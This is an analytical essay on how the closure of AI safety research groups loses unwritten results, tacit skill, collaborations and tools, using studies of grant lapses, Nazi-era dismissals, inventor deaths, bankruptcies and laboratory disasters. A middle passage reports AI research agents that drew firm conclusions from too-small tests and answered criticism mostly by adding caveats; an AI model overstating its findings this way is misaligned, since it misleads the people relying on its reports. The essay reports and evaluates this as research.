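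Kross, who found the secrecy understandable, suggested that MIRI might become a place where the best researchers shared everything with each other and nothing with outsiders. This might be a sensible way to handle dangerous ideas, but such an organisation would be about the worst kind to close, because all its unpublished findings would be in one place.

Kross also argued that the newer alignment groups resembled each other more than they resembled MIRI, and that the field needed more variety. A commenter replied that it may be a good sign when researchers independently arrive at similar agendas. Either way, groups with similar approaches probably know many of the same things, so the field would lose little knowledge if one of them closed. By Kross's description, no other group was similar enough to MIRI to preserve its knowledge in this way.

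### Whether newcomers would continue the work

Even if a group writes everything down before it closes, someone still has to want to use it. Soares has argued that alignment researchers seldom build on each other's directions, or "stack" in his terms. If they did, a team with four times as many skilled researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. But he thinks that anyone with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. He named Yudkowsky and four other researchers, and saw no case in which one sped up another's programme. He thought supporting staff and like-minded collaborators might double a leader's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

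If he is right, a closure can do terrible damage to the group's own line of research while barely affecting others. Its work would stall because newcomers have their own ideas, but the leaders of other lines of research were not relying on its results. Whether the group's leader kept working would also matter more than whether the group survived, and a theorist might need only a modest grant to continue.

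Soares illustrated his worry with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years. Adding leaders would not bring success any sooner. If the knowledge behind an approach disappeared in its tenth year, whoever restarted it would have lost ten years of progress.

One commenter suggested treating each leader's time to success as random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 30 years. If *n* leaders work separately, the expected wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years, the same as if their work had added together perfectly. Ten leaders would need three years on average and nine would need three years and four months, so losing one adds four months to the expected wait.

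But under an exponential distribution, a leader who has worked on a direction for ten years is no closer to success than someone who started today. The closed group's accumulated knowledge would then be worth nothing, and the field would have lost only a worker. The commenter probably didn't intend this, and it is no more believable than a fixed 30 years. Still, the disagreement between the two models is about how research progresses. Closures destroy more if research in a direction builds steadily towards an answer, and less if it is a series of independent attempts.

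Other commenters doubted that researchers start from scratch as completely as Soares suggested. One argued that earlier work helps even those who reject it, because they can see which obvious ideas people have explored. This is plausible, but it works only if the earlier researchers published their failures. Another commenter partly blamed the culture of alignment forums, where inventing your own formalism is more fun and earns more approval than extending someone else's. If that's the reason, a funder could keep a stalled research direction going by paying someone to work on it. A third pointed out that good researchers should expect to be mediocre managers, so Soares's failed attempts at coordination do not show that coordination is impossible.

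Soares was describing people who open up new research directions, and he explicitly excluded incremental work. His claim therefore applies better to MIRI's agent foundations team than to a company team running experiments on a shared language model. It is also one person's impression of a small field, although he was well placed to form it.

### From tacit to irreplaceable

Tacit expertise does not necessarily vanish when a group closes, though people who call it irreplaceable often argue that it does because nobody can write it down. In the laser study, much of what looked tacit merely had not been written down. Skills that really are tacit can still be taught in person or recreated. The physicists who could not learn to build the laser from papers did learn from people who had built one. The Soviet designers had nobody to teach them, but they recreated the skills they needed in four years.

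Skills can also become unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a single technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. The researcher who can spot a bad lie detector may find that newer language models make different mistakes, which would make part of her skill obsolete whether or not her team survives. Her habit of asking what else a detector might have learnt, such as sentence length, should last longer.

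Experienced people's judgement can also be wrong. The laboratory that gave the impression that electrodes needed precise machining was mistaken, even though it had a working laser. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Weapons designers could correct their judgement through test explosions. A safety researcher who thinks a method will fail on systems far more capable than today's can't yet test that, so it is hard to tell how much of a closed group's judgement was knowledge rather than confidence.

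MacKenzie and Spinardi identify a real danger, that the last people with a skill will stop practising it before they have taught anyone else. This can happen without a closure and doesn't always follow from one. If all five interpretability researchers go on to supervise students, they may pass on more of their judgement than they did when they worked only with each other.

### What AI agents can work out again

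Unwritten knowledge would matter much less if AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could cheaply redo a closed group's research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put agents in a position similar to a newcomer's after a closure. They gave the agents the central question of an unpublished paper but none of its findings, and asked members of the original team to grade the result.

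They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike any it has processed before. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers from the original teams rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

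The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but then drew firm conclusions from tests too small to support them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, never tried another, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

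If successors tend to begin with the same ideas as their predecessors, as these agents did, they need a record of early failures. Agents could also rediscover some of those failures much faster, perhaps running the abandoned lie-detection experiments in days instead of four months. But the method looked excellent on small models, and an agent as hasty as these might have stopped there and declared success.

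The two cases are useful mainly for comparing engineering with judgement, because the same agents managed the first and failed at the second on the same projects. They can't show how often agents fail or what agents will never be able to do. An inability to run experiments can't explain the rejections, and a lack of resources probably can't either, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same failures when they repeated the second project with a different model and different software (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex).

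It is less certain that the agents lacked judgement. Some of the paper's co-authors attribute the failures to faulty reasoning, or to the agents fixing on an early idea. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this bias.

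The experiment's biggest gap as evidence about closures is that nobody gave the same questions to skilled human newcomers. The original researchers had spent months on them, and a good outsider given six days might also have produced a poor paper. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents lacked something that any competent researcher has or something that only these groups had learnt. The organisers plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the answer may change quickly.

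The agents did keep running logs of their work and report failed hypotheses thoroughly, which most human teams don't do. A group that does much of its research through agents could therefore leave far fewer unwritten results when it closes, if someone keeps the logs and is willing to release them.

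## Where researchers go after a closure

Apart from papers, code and logs, most of what a closed group knew leaves in its members' heads, so whether that knowledge stays in use depends on their careers. For example, one member of the interpretability team can tell when a lie detector has learnt the wrong thing. For that skill to stay in use, she has to stay in AI safety research, though a product team may well pay her more. Her new work also has to be fairly close to lie detection, because a job testing whether models could help someone make a pathogen would use little of what she knows. And she has to be free to use her knowledge, which she may not be if her old employer treats the team's abandoned experiments as confidential.

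In an example with invented numbers, a group of 25 closes and 20 of its members (80%) stay in research. Of those, 16 (80%) stay in AI safety, and half of the 16 stay on their old topic, which leaves eight people, or 32% of the group. If three-quarters of the eight are free to use what they know, the final count is six people, or 24% of the group. No step removes more than half of the remaining people, but together the steps remove 19 of the original 25.

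Each percentage must be a share of only the people who remained after the previous step. If a survey found that half of a group's former members still worked on its topic, that figure would already exclude everyone who had quit research, so multiplying it by the first two shares would count those departures twice.

The share of knowledge that gets through also differs from the share of people who do. Suppose three of the 25 know why a method failed, and each has a 24% chance of passing all four steps. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. If the knowledge depends on two particular people, the chance that both pass is only 0.24², or about 6%, and they would still have to find jobs together. Both calculations assume that people's outcomes are independent, which they often aren't. For example, one confidentiality agreement could stop all three people from sharing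 why the method failed.

Researchers who change topics but stay in AI safety can still answer questions about their old work. If three-quarters of the 16 who stay are free to talk, the field can consult 12 of the original 25, at least until they forget the details. Nobody seems to have measured any of these shares after an AI safety closure, but economists have studied parts of this process in other fields.

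### When a laboratory's grant lapses

The best evidence on the first step comes from American biomedical laboratories whose grants arrived late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked universities' spending records to earnings and tax data to see whether people who had worked in a laboratory later held a job in the United States. They studied laboratories that depended on a single R01, a standard research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and compared those whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with those whose funding continued. They compared how much each group changed over time, so fixed differences between the groups cannot explain the result.

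An interruption raised the probability that someone was not working in the US by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase, so the rate must have risen from about 7 or 8% to about 10 or 11%. Tham and colleagues then used the 2020 census and publication data to trace the people whom the interruption had pushed out of US employment. About half appear to have left the country permanently and become 90% less likely to publish in a given year.

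Those last two figures apply to only about three in every hundred people in interrupted laboratories. The other 97 either kept working or would have had no American job even without the interruption.

The title takes the point of view of the United States, which loses knowledge when a researcher emigrates. Biomedicine as a whole keeps that knowledge if she continues the same experiments in Toronto. But given such a steep fall in publishing, most of the emigrants don't seem to have continued their work abroad.

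Laboratories with more than one grant showed no such effect, presumably because another grant could cover people's wages. A team inside a large AI company is in a similar position because the company can pay the team from other budgets. A small nonprofit with one main funder looks more like a single-grant laboratory. However, employment records show only that people kept a job. If a second grant paid for a different project, some of them may have had to change topic to stay.

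For AI safety, this is a serious gap in the evidence. Many safety researchers can train and test language models, and plenty of employers outside the field want people who can do that. A researcher who left lie detection to improve a shopping assistant would appear in tax records as continuously employed, probably at a higher salary. The biomedical study would therefore have missed the kind of exit that is most worrying for AI safety. A late grant is also a milder shock than a closure, because the laboratory still exists and the money may still arrive, so we can't use the 3 points to estimate how many people a closure would drive out.

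### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

The evidence on what happens over decades comes from a far worse event, the Nazi purge of universities. In April 1933 the new government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university scientists, who had a Jewish grandparent or whom it considered politically unreliable. It extended the law to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how the dismissals and Allied bombing a few years later affected research. Departments' staff losses ranged from nobody to most of their scientists, and damage to their buildings ranged from none to total destruction.

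Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. If research output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th.

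Waldinger's (2012) draft of the same paper covers the staff and publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, and by 1970 they may have been slightly ahead, perhaps because they rebuilt with better facilities. Departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980, almost 50 years after most of the dismissals.

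The decline of whole universities or regions can't easily explain this. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists, so losses varied widely within one university. Waldinger also got similar results when he excluded the East German and Austrian universities.

Losing a leading scientist did much more harm. When a department lost someone in the top 5% by quality, its long-run output fell 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist. On the same bell curve, that would move an average department down to between the 24th and 5th percentiles. The dismissed physicists were 15% of German and Austrian physicists, but their papers had received 64% of the citations to work from before 1933.

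Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers, or a third, by 1980. The dismissed scientists themselves produced only 1,181, about an eighth as many, so most of the loss must have come through their effect on who else worked there. Some of it occurred because the departments shrank, but Waldinger thinks it mattered more that they hired weaker scientists from then on, especially if they had lost good ones. He doubts that the scientists who remained became less productive because they no longer had brilliant colleagues nearby.

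His explanation depends on a department surviving and hiring badly for decades, so it doesn't carry over to the closure of a whole institute, such as FHI. The German experience is closer to a company that loses its best safety researchers but keeps a reduced safety effort going, because good candidates may then prefer to work elsewhere.

It also means that the 9,576 papers are not a measure of what science lost. A study that looks only at the departments people left will count every successful émigré as a loss, but a talented chemist who might have joined Göttingen in 1950 may have done equally good work in Zurich. Some of the damage was surely a loss to science as a whole, since Waldinger found in other work that the dismissals harmed the doctoral students whose departments lost professors.

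### What the émigrés did elsewhere

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most of those found university posts abroad. Most of the very few who stayed in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom lost their posts. Of those 93, 26 became professionally active in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Smaller numbers found work in Latin America, Turkey, Palestine, Scandinavia, Switzerland and a few other countries. These counts add up to at least 84, so unless some chemists are counted under two countries, about nine in ten found work abroad, despite an economic depression and a good deal of prejudice.

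Gertrud Kornfeld's career shows how uncertain a researcher's next position could be. In 1933 she was studying photochemistry, the chemistry of light, at the University of Berlin. She couldn't find a position in England, so she went to Vienna on a fellowship from an association of American university women, then moved to the United States. She ended up at Kodak, which made photographic film, so she presumably stayed close to her subject. Her colleague there, Arnold Weissberger, had also failed to get a university post in Britain, and someone had judged him "unsuitable for industry". By 1944 he and a co-inventor held a Kodak patent on chemicals called couplers.

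To measure the effect on American chemistry, Moser and colleagues sorted patents into 166 technical classes. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of these, and the other 106 had patents by German chemists but none by these émigrés. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which nobody had chosen with American prospects in mind, and got 71%. They conclude that 31% is too low, and they have historical reasons for thinking so, since Britain often got the most prominent scientists and prejudice kept émigrés out of some of the most promising American research. But the two estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the effect,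 and the estimates shrank noticeably when the researchers allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

The rise came mainly from American inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who already worked in those fields did not become more productive. Thirteen of the 26 émigrés produced only 157 patents between 1920 and 1970, far too few to explain much of the rise. The gain took years to arrive. People who had patented with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and continued through the 1950s, as did many of their own co-inventors.

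This is large-scale redistribution, but it happened mostly through people who had never worked in Germany. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who takes a new job might do more for her topic by drawing in three newcomers than by continuing her own experiments. If that takes her seven years, though, she will miss a four-year deadline like the one OpenAI gave its Superalignment team.

We cannot subtract the American gain from the German loss to find out what chemistry lost overall, because Waldinger counted papers from university departments in three sciences and the émigré study counted patents in one. The American figure also compares fields, so it doesn't measure how much more the same chemists would have achieved if Germany had let them stay. The two studies do show that a department's permanent loss can be a large gain elsewhere, so looking only at Göttingen or only at Kodak would give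 a badly wrong estimate of the total.

New arrivals don't always expand a field. Moser and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Borjas and Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because both groups competed for the same journal space and resources. If AI safety has a fixed number of research posts in the year after a closure, an experienced researcher who finds one may take it from someone else.

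### How much depends on the place

Even a researcher who finds a post on her old topic may get less done there. *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025) estimates how much of a scientist's output depends on the institution by following life scientists who changed jobs. The study tracked over 180,000 authors in 15 journals, including more than 19,000 who moved. It measured output by how often someone appeared as first author or one of the last two, with more weight for highly cited papers and prominent journals.

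Chandra and Xu found that when scientists changed institutions, their output changed by 50 to 60% of the difference in average output between the two places. A scientist who moved to an institution where the average researcher produces 20% less would therefore produce about 10 to 12% less. Her output would fall by the full 20% if it depended entirely on the place, and wouldn't change if it depended entirely on her. Scientists who moved to more productive places gained slightly more than those who moved to less productive places lost.

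The paper's summary rather misleadingly attributes 50 to 60% of a scientist's output to the institution. The estimate concerns differences between institutions, so a scientist who moves between two equally productive ones should expect no change in output.

A closure therefore needn't make researchers less productive. The effect depends on whether they move somewhere better or worse. Some host institutions are well worth leaving, as Sandberg's account of FHI's dealings with Oxford suggests. But the scientists in this study mostly had some choice about when and where to go, whereas people whose group has just closed may have to take whatever position is available.

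The presence of star researchers, whom Chandra and Xu define as the top 5% by output at each institution, accounted for more than two-thirds of the institution's effect. In a group of 25, that would be one person. After a closure, the junior members could all find respectable jobs and still do less well than before, because they no longer work with that person.

This doesn't fit easily with Waldinger's view that stars matter mainly because they help a department hire well. Both could be right, since a place with stars probably also has better recruits and more money. Chandra and Xu report that more productive institutions spend more on research and win more grants, though they don't claim that this causes the higher productivity. After a closure, it matters which effect is larger. If a star mainly attracts good people, she can do the same elsewhere, and most of the benefit will follow her.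 But if she mainly helps the colleagues she already has, they lose that help when the group scatters.

In the life sciences, the effect of the institution hasn't shrunk in recent decades, despite video calls and forums. This may not hold for all AI safety research, because biologists need laboratories and expensive instruments, while someone working on MIRI's sort of mathematics needs neither. The size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as output. Chandra and Xu cite an earlier study by Lerner and colleagues, in which universities accounted for only a fifth of the differences in research that patents later cited. Chandra and Xu's paper has not been peer reviewed, so their figure of 50 to 60% is best read as a sign that the place matters a good deal.

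### Who is hiring in AI safety

AI safety researchers have had a much better job market than the hostile one the chemists of 1933 faced. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, between March 2023 and March 2026. Its total works out to about 100 jobs a month. By comparison, the Mission Alignment team that OpenAI disbanded had seven members. Many of these jobs will not have suited researchers, but 80,000 Hours reports in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that research is still the skill that employers on its board want most. It also warns that its links with nonprofits may lead it to miss good jobs in other sectors.

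The few vacancies with available details favour experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. An explicitly senior title appeared on 46% of the roles, and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The count covers one day and comes from a small unofficial project, which notes that organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them. If the count is roughly typical, senior members of a closed group should find work in the field fairly easily, but junior members may have to leave it.

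A shortage of junior posts could affect the field's knowledge as well as the people who don't get them. In American chemistry, the gain came through newcomers who entered the émigrés' fields. An experienced safety researcher who joins an organisation full of other experienced researchers has fewer people to teach. Fellowships and university supervision can make up for some of this, but a fellow who can't find a job after a few months with a mentor won't keep the mentor's judgement in the field for long.

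Growth also makes the field's older groups more important. According to *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track*, a blog post by the recruiter Zero G Talent, AI safety grew from the equivalent of roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to over 1,100 in 2025. A recruiter is a weak source for this, and the boundary of the field is vague. But if the figures are roughly right, at most about a third of the people working in AI safety in 2025 could have been working in it three years earlier. The field has enough new researchers to replace the number who leave after a closure, but far fewer who remember what people tried before 2022.

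None of these sources shows what people did after they left a particular group. A job board lists openings but does not show whether each one went to someone from a closed team, a new graduate or nobody. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left the company by August 2024, but his estimate does not show how many of them left the field. No published study seems to follow AI safety researchers from one job to the next.

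An active job market should therefore help most with the first two steps. It can't do much to keep a researcher on her old topic, because employers advertise for the work they want done, and that work may have changed after a few years of rapid progress in AI. A funder who wants a particular line of research to continue will probably have to pay for it directly.

### What former staff are free to use

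The studies of chemists and biologists are least helpful on the last step because they measure output from papers and patents, where people who work in secret hardly appear. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry partly for this reason. Émigré physicists helped build the atomic bomb, but much of what they produced was classified, and they rarely patented it.

When a safety researcher moves from one AI company to another, her knowledge stays in the field but may benefit only her new employer. If she publishes nothing there, outsiders may wrongly conclude that she has stopped doing safety research. Outsiders may also overestimate how much knowledge a researcher passes on after moving to a university. She may publish often but keep quiet about the experiments that would have been most useful to her new colleagues, because they belong to her former employer.

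Confidentiality should do more damage to unwritten results than to tacit knowledge. A contract can forbid her to describe how the simpler detector failed on larger models, but it can hardly stop her from noticing when a new detector has the same fault. She can also tell a colleague that she wouldn't start with that method, which might save him four months. But if she can't explain why, he has to take her word for it, as Kross complained outsiders had to take MIRI's. He also won't know whether her objection still applies when the models change.

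## Collaborators, code and tools lost when a team splits

After a closure, a researcher may be unable to continue her work even if she stays in AI safety, keeps her old topic and is free to use everything she knows. The work may have depended on her colleagues and on tools that belonged to her employer.

Suppose two of the five interpretability researchers have gone to a rival company, one to a government institute and two to a university, and all five still work on lie detection. Few closures could preserve more of the members' individual knowledge.

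### How a team can know more than its members

The five team members knew each other's areas of expertise. When a detector worked poorly on long documents, they skipped the literature search and asked the colleague who had spent a month on that problem, who could usually settle it in ten minutes. Psychologists call this arrangement transactive memory. It spares people from learning everything themselves, but it fails once they don't know whom to ask or the person who knows can't answer.

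They also had a shorthand. After the sentence-length problem had delayed them by four months, someone only had to say "length" in a meeting and everybody would check whether the new detector had picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. A new colleague can learn in five minutes what the word refers to, but she won't yet have the habit of checking.

The member who tries to break every result could stop a project with one sentence, because her colleagues had seen her proved right and knew she didn't object for fun. Her new colleagues at the government institute haven't seen that, so when she makes the same objection, they reasonably want to argue about it. Her judgement is as good as it was, but it will have less effect until they have worked with her for a while.

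The member who trains the detectors never learnt to build good test data because someone else always did it. If nobody at his new employer can do it, he'll have to learn or use worse data.

Five people form ten working pairs. After the split, eight of those pairs no longer share an employer, even though all five people have stayed in the field. *Inventor Teams, Invention Quality, and Occupational Contexts* (Dorner, Gaessler and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes a person's skills, which move with her, from trust and cooperation, which depend on the relationships between team members and can't move with any one of them.

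The value of a collaboration is hard to measure because researchers usually choose when to end it. If two researchers stop working together and then publish less, the reason may be that they had run out of ideas. Economists therefore look for events that separate collaborators for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Losing a co-author and losing a colleague

The Nazi dismissals sent scientists abroad, weakened their old departments for decades, and separated many from collaborators who stayed in Germany. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) used publication records for the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938 to test which of the scientists who stayed had lower output after the government dismissed a colleague or collaborator.

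Losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for a similar test. Losing other members of the department had no detectable effect, regardless of how many left or how good they were. Waldinger also detected no effect from losing colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

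Only scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years became less productive. Those who lost a particularly good co-author also published fewer papers of the kind they had written without him, so the missing joint papers can't fully explain the decline.

If this holds for AI safety, a closure does more harm to a team whose members write their papers together, as company research teams often do, than to a loose institute whose members work in the same place but write separately. FHI, with its eccentrics and its dislike of planning meetings, sounds closer to the loose kind, though Sandberg's caption about "shared brains" suggests he would disagree.

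He may be right, because physics and chemistry were mature subjects in 1933, with agreed methods and journals, and a researcher could continue her work whoever her colleagues were. In a field without settled methods, a conversation over lunch may decide what someone works on for the next five years, even if it doesn't change how many papers she publishes. The departments Waldinger studied also survived, so most of their scientists still had plenty of colleagues to talk to.

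In this study, separation was enough to lower output, even without a death. Scientists of the time discussed research by letter, but it must have been hard to keep publishing with someone the regime had expelled, so the separation was much harsher than in most closures.

### When a collaborator dies

An unexpected death ends a collaboration completely and usually has nothing to do with how well the research was going. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died by age 60. They paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who died with the co-inventors of their living matches.

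Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, was down by 15%. So the typical inventor had still not adequately replaced one lost partner.

Jaravel and colleagues checked whether the decline after the death came from disruption at the employer or from the survivors' loss of useful contacts. They looked at people who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but had never shared a patent with them, and at people who had only a co-inventor in common with the dead inventor. They concluded that neither explanation accounts for the decline. It was larger where the survivor and the dead inventor had worked together intensively, and it mainly affected the kind of patents they had produced together, although the survivors' other patents declined too.

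The value of a partnership also seems to grow as the partners work together. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that two inventors learn over several projects how to work with each other. They reject the explanation that the two were merely a good match, which would make the partnership worth as much in the first year as in the tenth. A replacement partner, however talented, therefore starts without that experience.

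More recent German evidence makes the employer look more important. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026) followed about 3,500 inventors for up to eight years after one of 845 collaborators died unexpectedly. The inventors' patenting fell by about 4% on average, a drop not reliably distinguishable from zero. Those who lost a collaborator at their own workplace showed no decline, but those who lost one elsewhere filed about 12% fewer patents.

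The paper's introduction gives the effect of losing an outside collaborator as an 8% fall in patents, but this appears to be a mistake. The estimated fall is 0.08 patents a year, which is about 12% of the 0.65 that the average inventor filed.

Poege and colleagues think employers protect the survivors by compensating for the lost colleague. Survivors did better at employers that were good at passing knowledge between staff and that hired many new inventors. Where the employer was weak at both, losing a colleague caused a sizeable fall in the survivors' output. These measures are rough, since the researchers inferred how well knowledge spread from how often inventors cited patents by colleagues they hadn't worked with. Even capable employers could not compensate for every loss, and the death of a highly productive colleague did reduce the survivors' output.

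The zero result for workplace deaths offers little reassurance about closures. In an earlier draft of the same project, Dorner and colleagues found that survivors were less likely than other inventors to leave their employer, probably because it wanted them to carry on the research. An employer that dissolves a team has usually decided not to replace it, so even the staff it reassigns are in much the same position as the German inventors whose employers couldn't replace what they had lost.

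### Why a closure is usually milder than a death

Studies of researchers' deaths probably overstate the damage a closure does to any one working relationship, because former colleagues keep what they know and can still read each other's drafts and write joint papers.

The German study supports this indirectly. About 60% of the outside collaborators who died had once worked at the same place as the survivor, before one or both moved. Their deaths did as much harm as those of collaborators who had never shared a workplace with the survivor, so survivors must still have been benefiting from people they no longer shared a workplace with. This is encouraging for the redistribution view because it means a working relationship can outlast a shared employer.

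But a closure separates everyone at once. Each of the five interpretability researchers loses up to four daily collaborators, while the inventors in these studies lost one. Multiplying 15% by four wouldn't give the combined effect, because the second loss might matter less than the first, or more if the people who could have covered for the first have gone too.

Where people go also matters. The researcher at the government institute and the two at the university could start a joint paper next month. The two at the rival company may be just as friendly with them, but can't discuss their new employer's unpublished results and would need its approval for a joint paper. If the other three had joined a second AI company, little joint work would be possible. The effect on the team's shared knowledge would be close to that of a death, even though everyone was still working on the right topic.

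Corporate bankruptcy resembles a group's closure more closely than a death does, because it scatters whole teams of living people. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, and that their teams became less stable. Inventors who relied heavily on teamwork suffered more than those who mostly worked alone. This difference suggests that breaking up teams itself does harm, since distraction and worse jobs would not obviously affect team-reliant inventors more. The larger fall in citations to disk-drive patents with many inventors also suggests this.

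The losses were smaller when an industrial company bought the bankrupt firm, or when former collaborators moved to a new employer together. In a working-paper version, Baghai and colleagues reported that people who had collaborated before were more likely to move jointly, and that inventors who relocated with their team became more productive. Employers presumably chose the best teams to hire whole, so some of that gain would have happened anyway. The finding is still a good reason for a funder or rival laboratory to make one offer to a whole team instead of competing for its members one by one. The obvious example of a team moving together in AI safety is the Governance of AI Program, which left FHI in 2021.

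### What laboratory fires and floods destroyed

Scientists who lost their equipment but kept their colleagues help show what tools contribute. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines 102 fires, floods, technical failures, acts of vandalism and similar events that damaged research laboratories between 1980 and 2012, excluding those with casualties among the scientists. It compares the heads of 244 damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere.

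Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when weighted by journal prominence. Their output had still not recovered 15 to 20 years later. Scientists in the same departments whose own laboratories were undamaged showed no decline, and those with less than $100,000 of damage showed no detectable decline. The decline therefore seems to have come from the loss of equipment rather than the upset of a fire in the building.

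Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment and materials *generic* if a laboratory can buy them, as with most microscopes, and *specialised* if the scientists made them for a particular line of research, as with a strain of animals bred for one disease. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, caused an estimated $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

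Scientists who lost only generic equipment produced less for two years and then caught up, often because insurance or the university paid for replacements. Their weighted output fell by about 6% on average, which Baruffaldi and Gaessler couldn't distinguish from zero. The German departments that Allied bombs had damaged recovered similarly. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced about 24% less on average and did not recover.

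Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that this comparison is weaker than their main result. The disasters struck more or less at random, but the amount of specialised equipment a laboratory had to lose was not random. Most scientists who lost specialised equipment also lost generic equipment.

Some scientists partly recovered from losing specialised equipment. Output fell by about 16% for those in laboratories older than the median, against 33% for those in newer ones. Scientists in the older laboratories were also the most likely to change topic. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that their old equipment had kept them on a subject that was running out of good questions. One scientist who changed careers at 59 called his new direction "vastly rewarding".

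This may turn out well for the scientist, but his old line of research has stalled, and a count of his papers wouldn't show that. The same could happen after an AI safety group closes, if its former members publish as much as ever on whatever their new employers' tools allow them to study.

### Code, data and models

There seems to be no equivalent study of software, so applying the findings to AI safety is a guess by analogy. Rented computing power, public software libraries and language models that anyone can download are generic tools. The five researchers' specialised tools were their code for recording a model's internal activity, a set of true and false statements they had checked by hand, and access to their employer's unreleased models.

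Unlike laboratory animals, code and data are very easy to copy, so a closing group can save all its software in an afternoon if the employer agrees. Software also goes out of date quickly in this field, and the laboratory study suggests that losing obsolete tools does less lasting harm.

When a company closes a team, the team's code usually stays on the company's servers. Members who leave the company lose access to it, and if nobody maintains it, it tends to stop working as the systems around it change.

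Baruffaldi and Gaessler argue that losing specialised equipment also means losing some knowledge, and this can be true of code. The five researchers' private files might contain a line that cuts every statement to the same length. That line would be the only trace of four months' work, but it wouldn't show why it was needed, so a stranger who inherited the files might delete it.

Coding agents have made it cheaper to replace lost code, though the evidence is thin. In a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but not the research. Model calls cost under $1,500 per project, and computing cost extra. Nobody timed human engineers on the same work, so the saving is unknown, but hiring a research engineer to do it would very likely cost more than the model calls did.

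These agents started from a research question and wrote whatever code suited them. Restoring a large internal system that connects to a company's own training software would be harder, particularly from outside the company. An agent that rebuilt the collection of true and false statements might also finish in a day but reintroduce the sentence-length flaw.

When researchers lose access to an unreleased model, agents can't rebuild it for them. A language model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and no programmer can work those out from a description of the model. Training a similar model would take a great deal of data and computing power, and the new model would have different faults.

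The former members can still test a rebuilt detector on models they can download, and they may learn a good deal. But they can't test whether it catches false answers from the model their old employer is about to release. Paying to use that model after its release wouldn't help, because customers normally receive only its answers, not the internal activity the detector reads.

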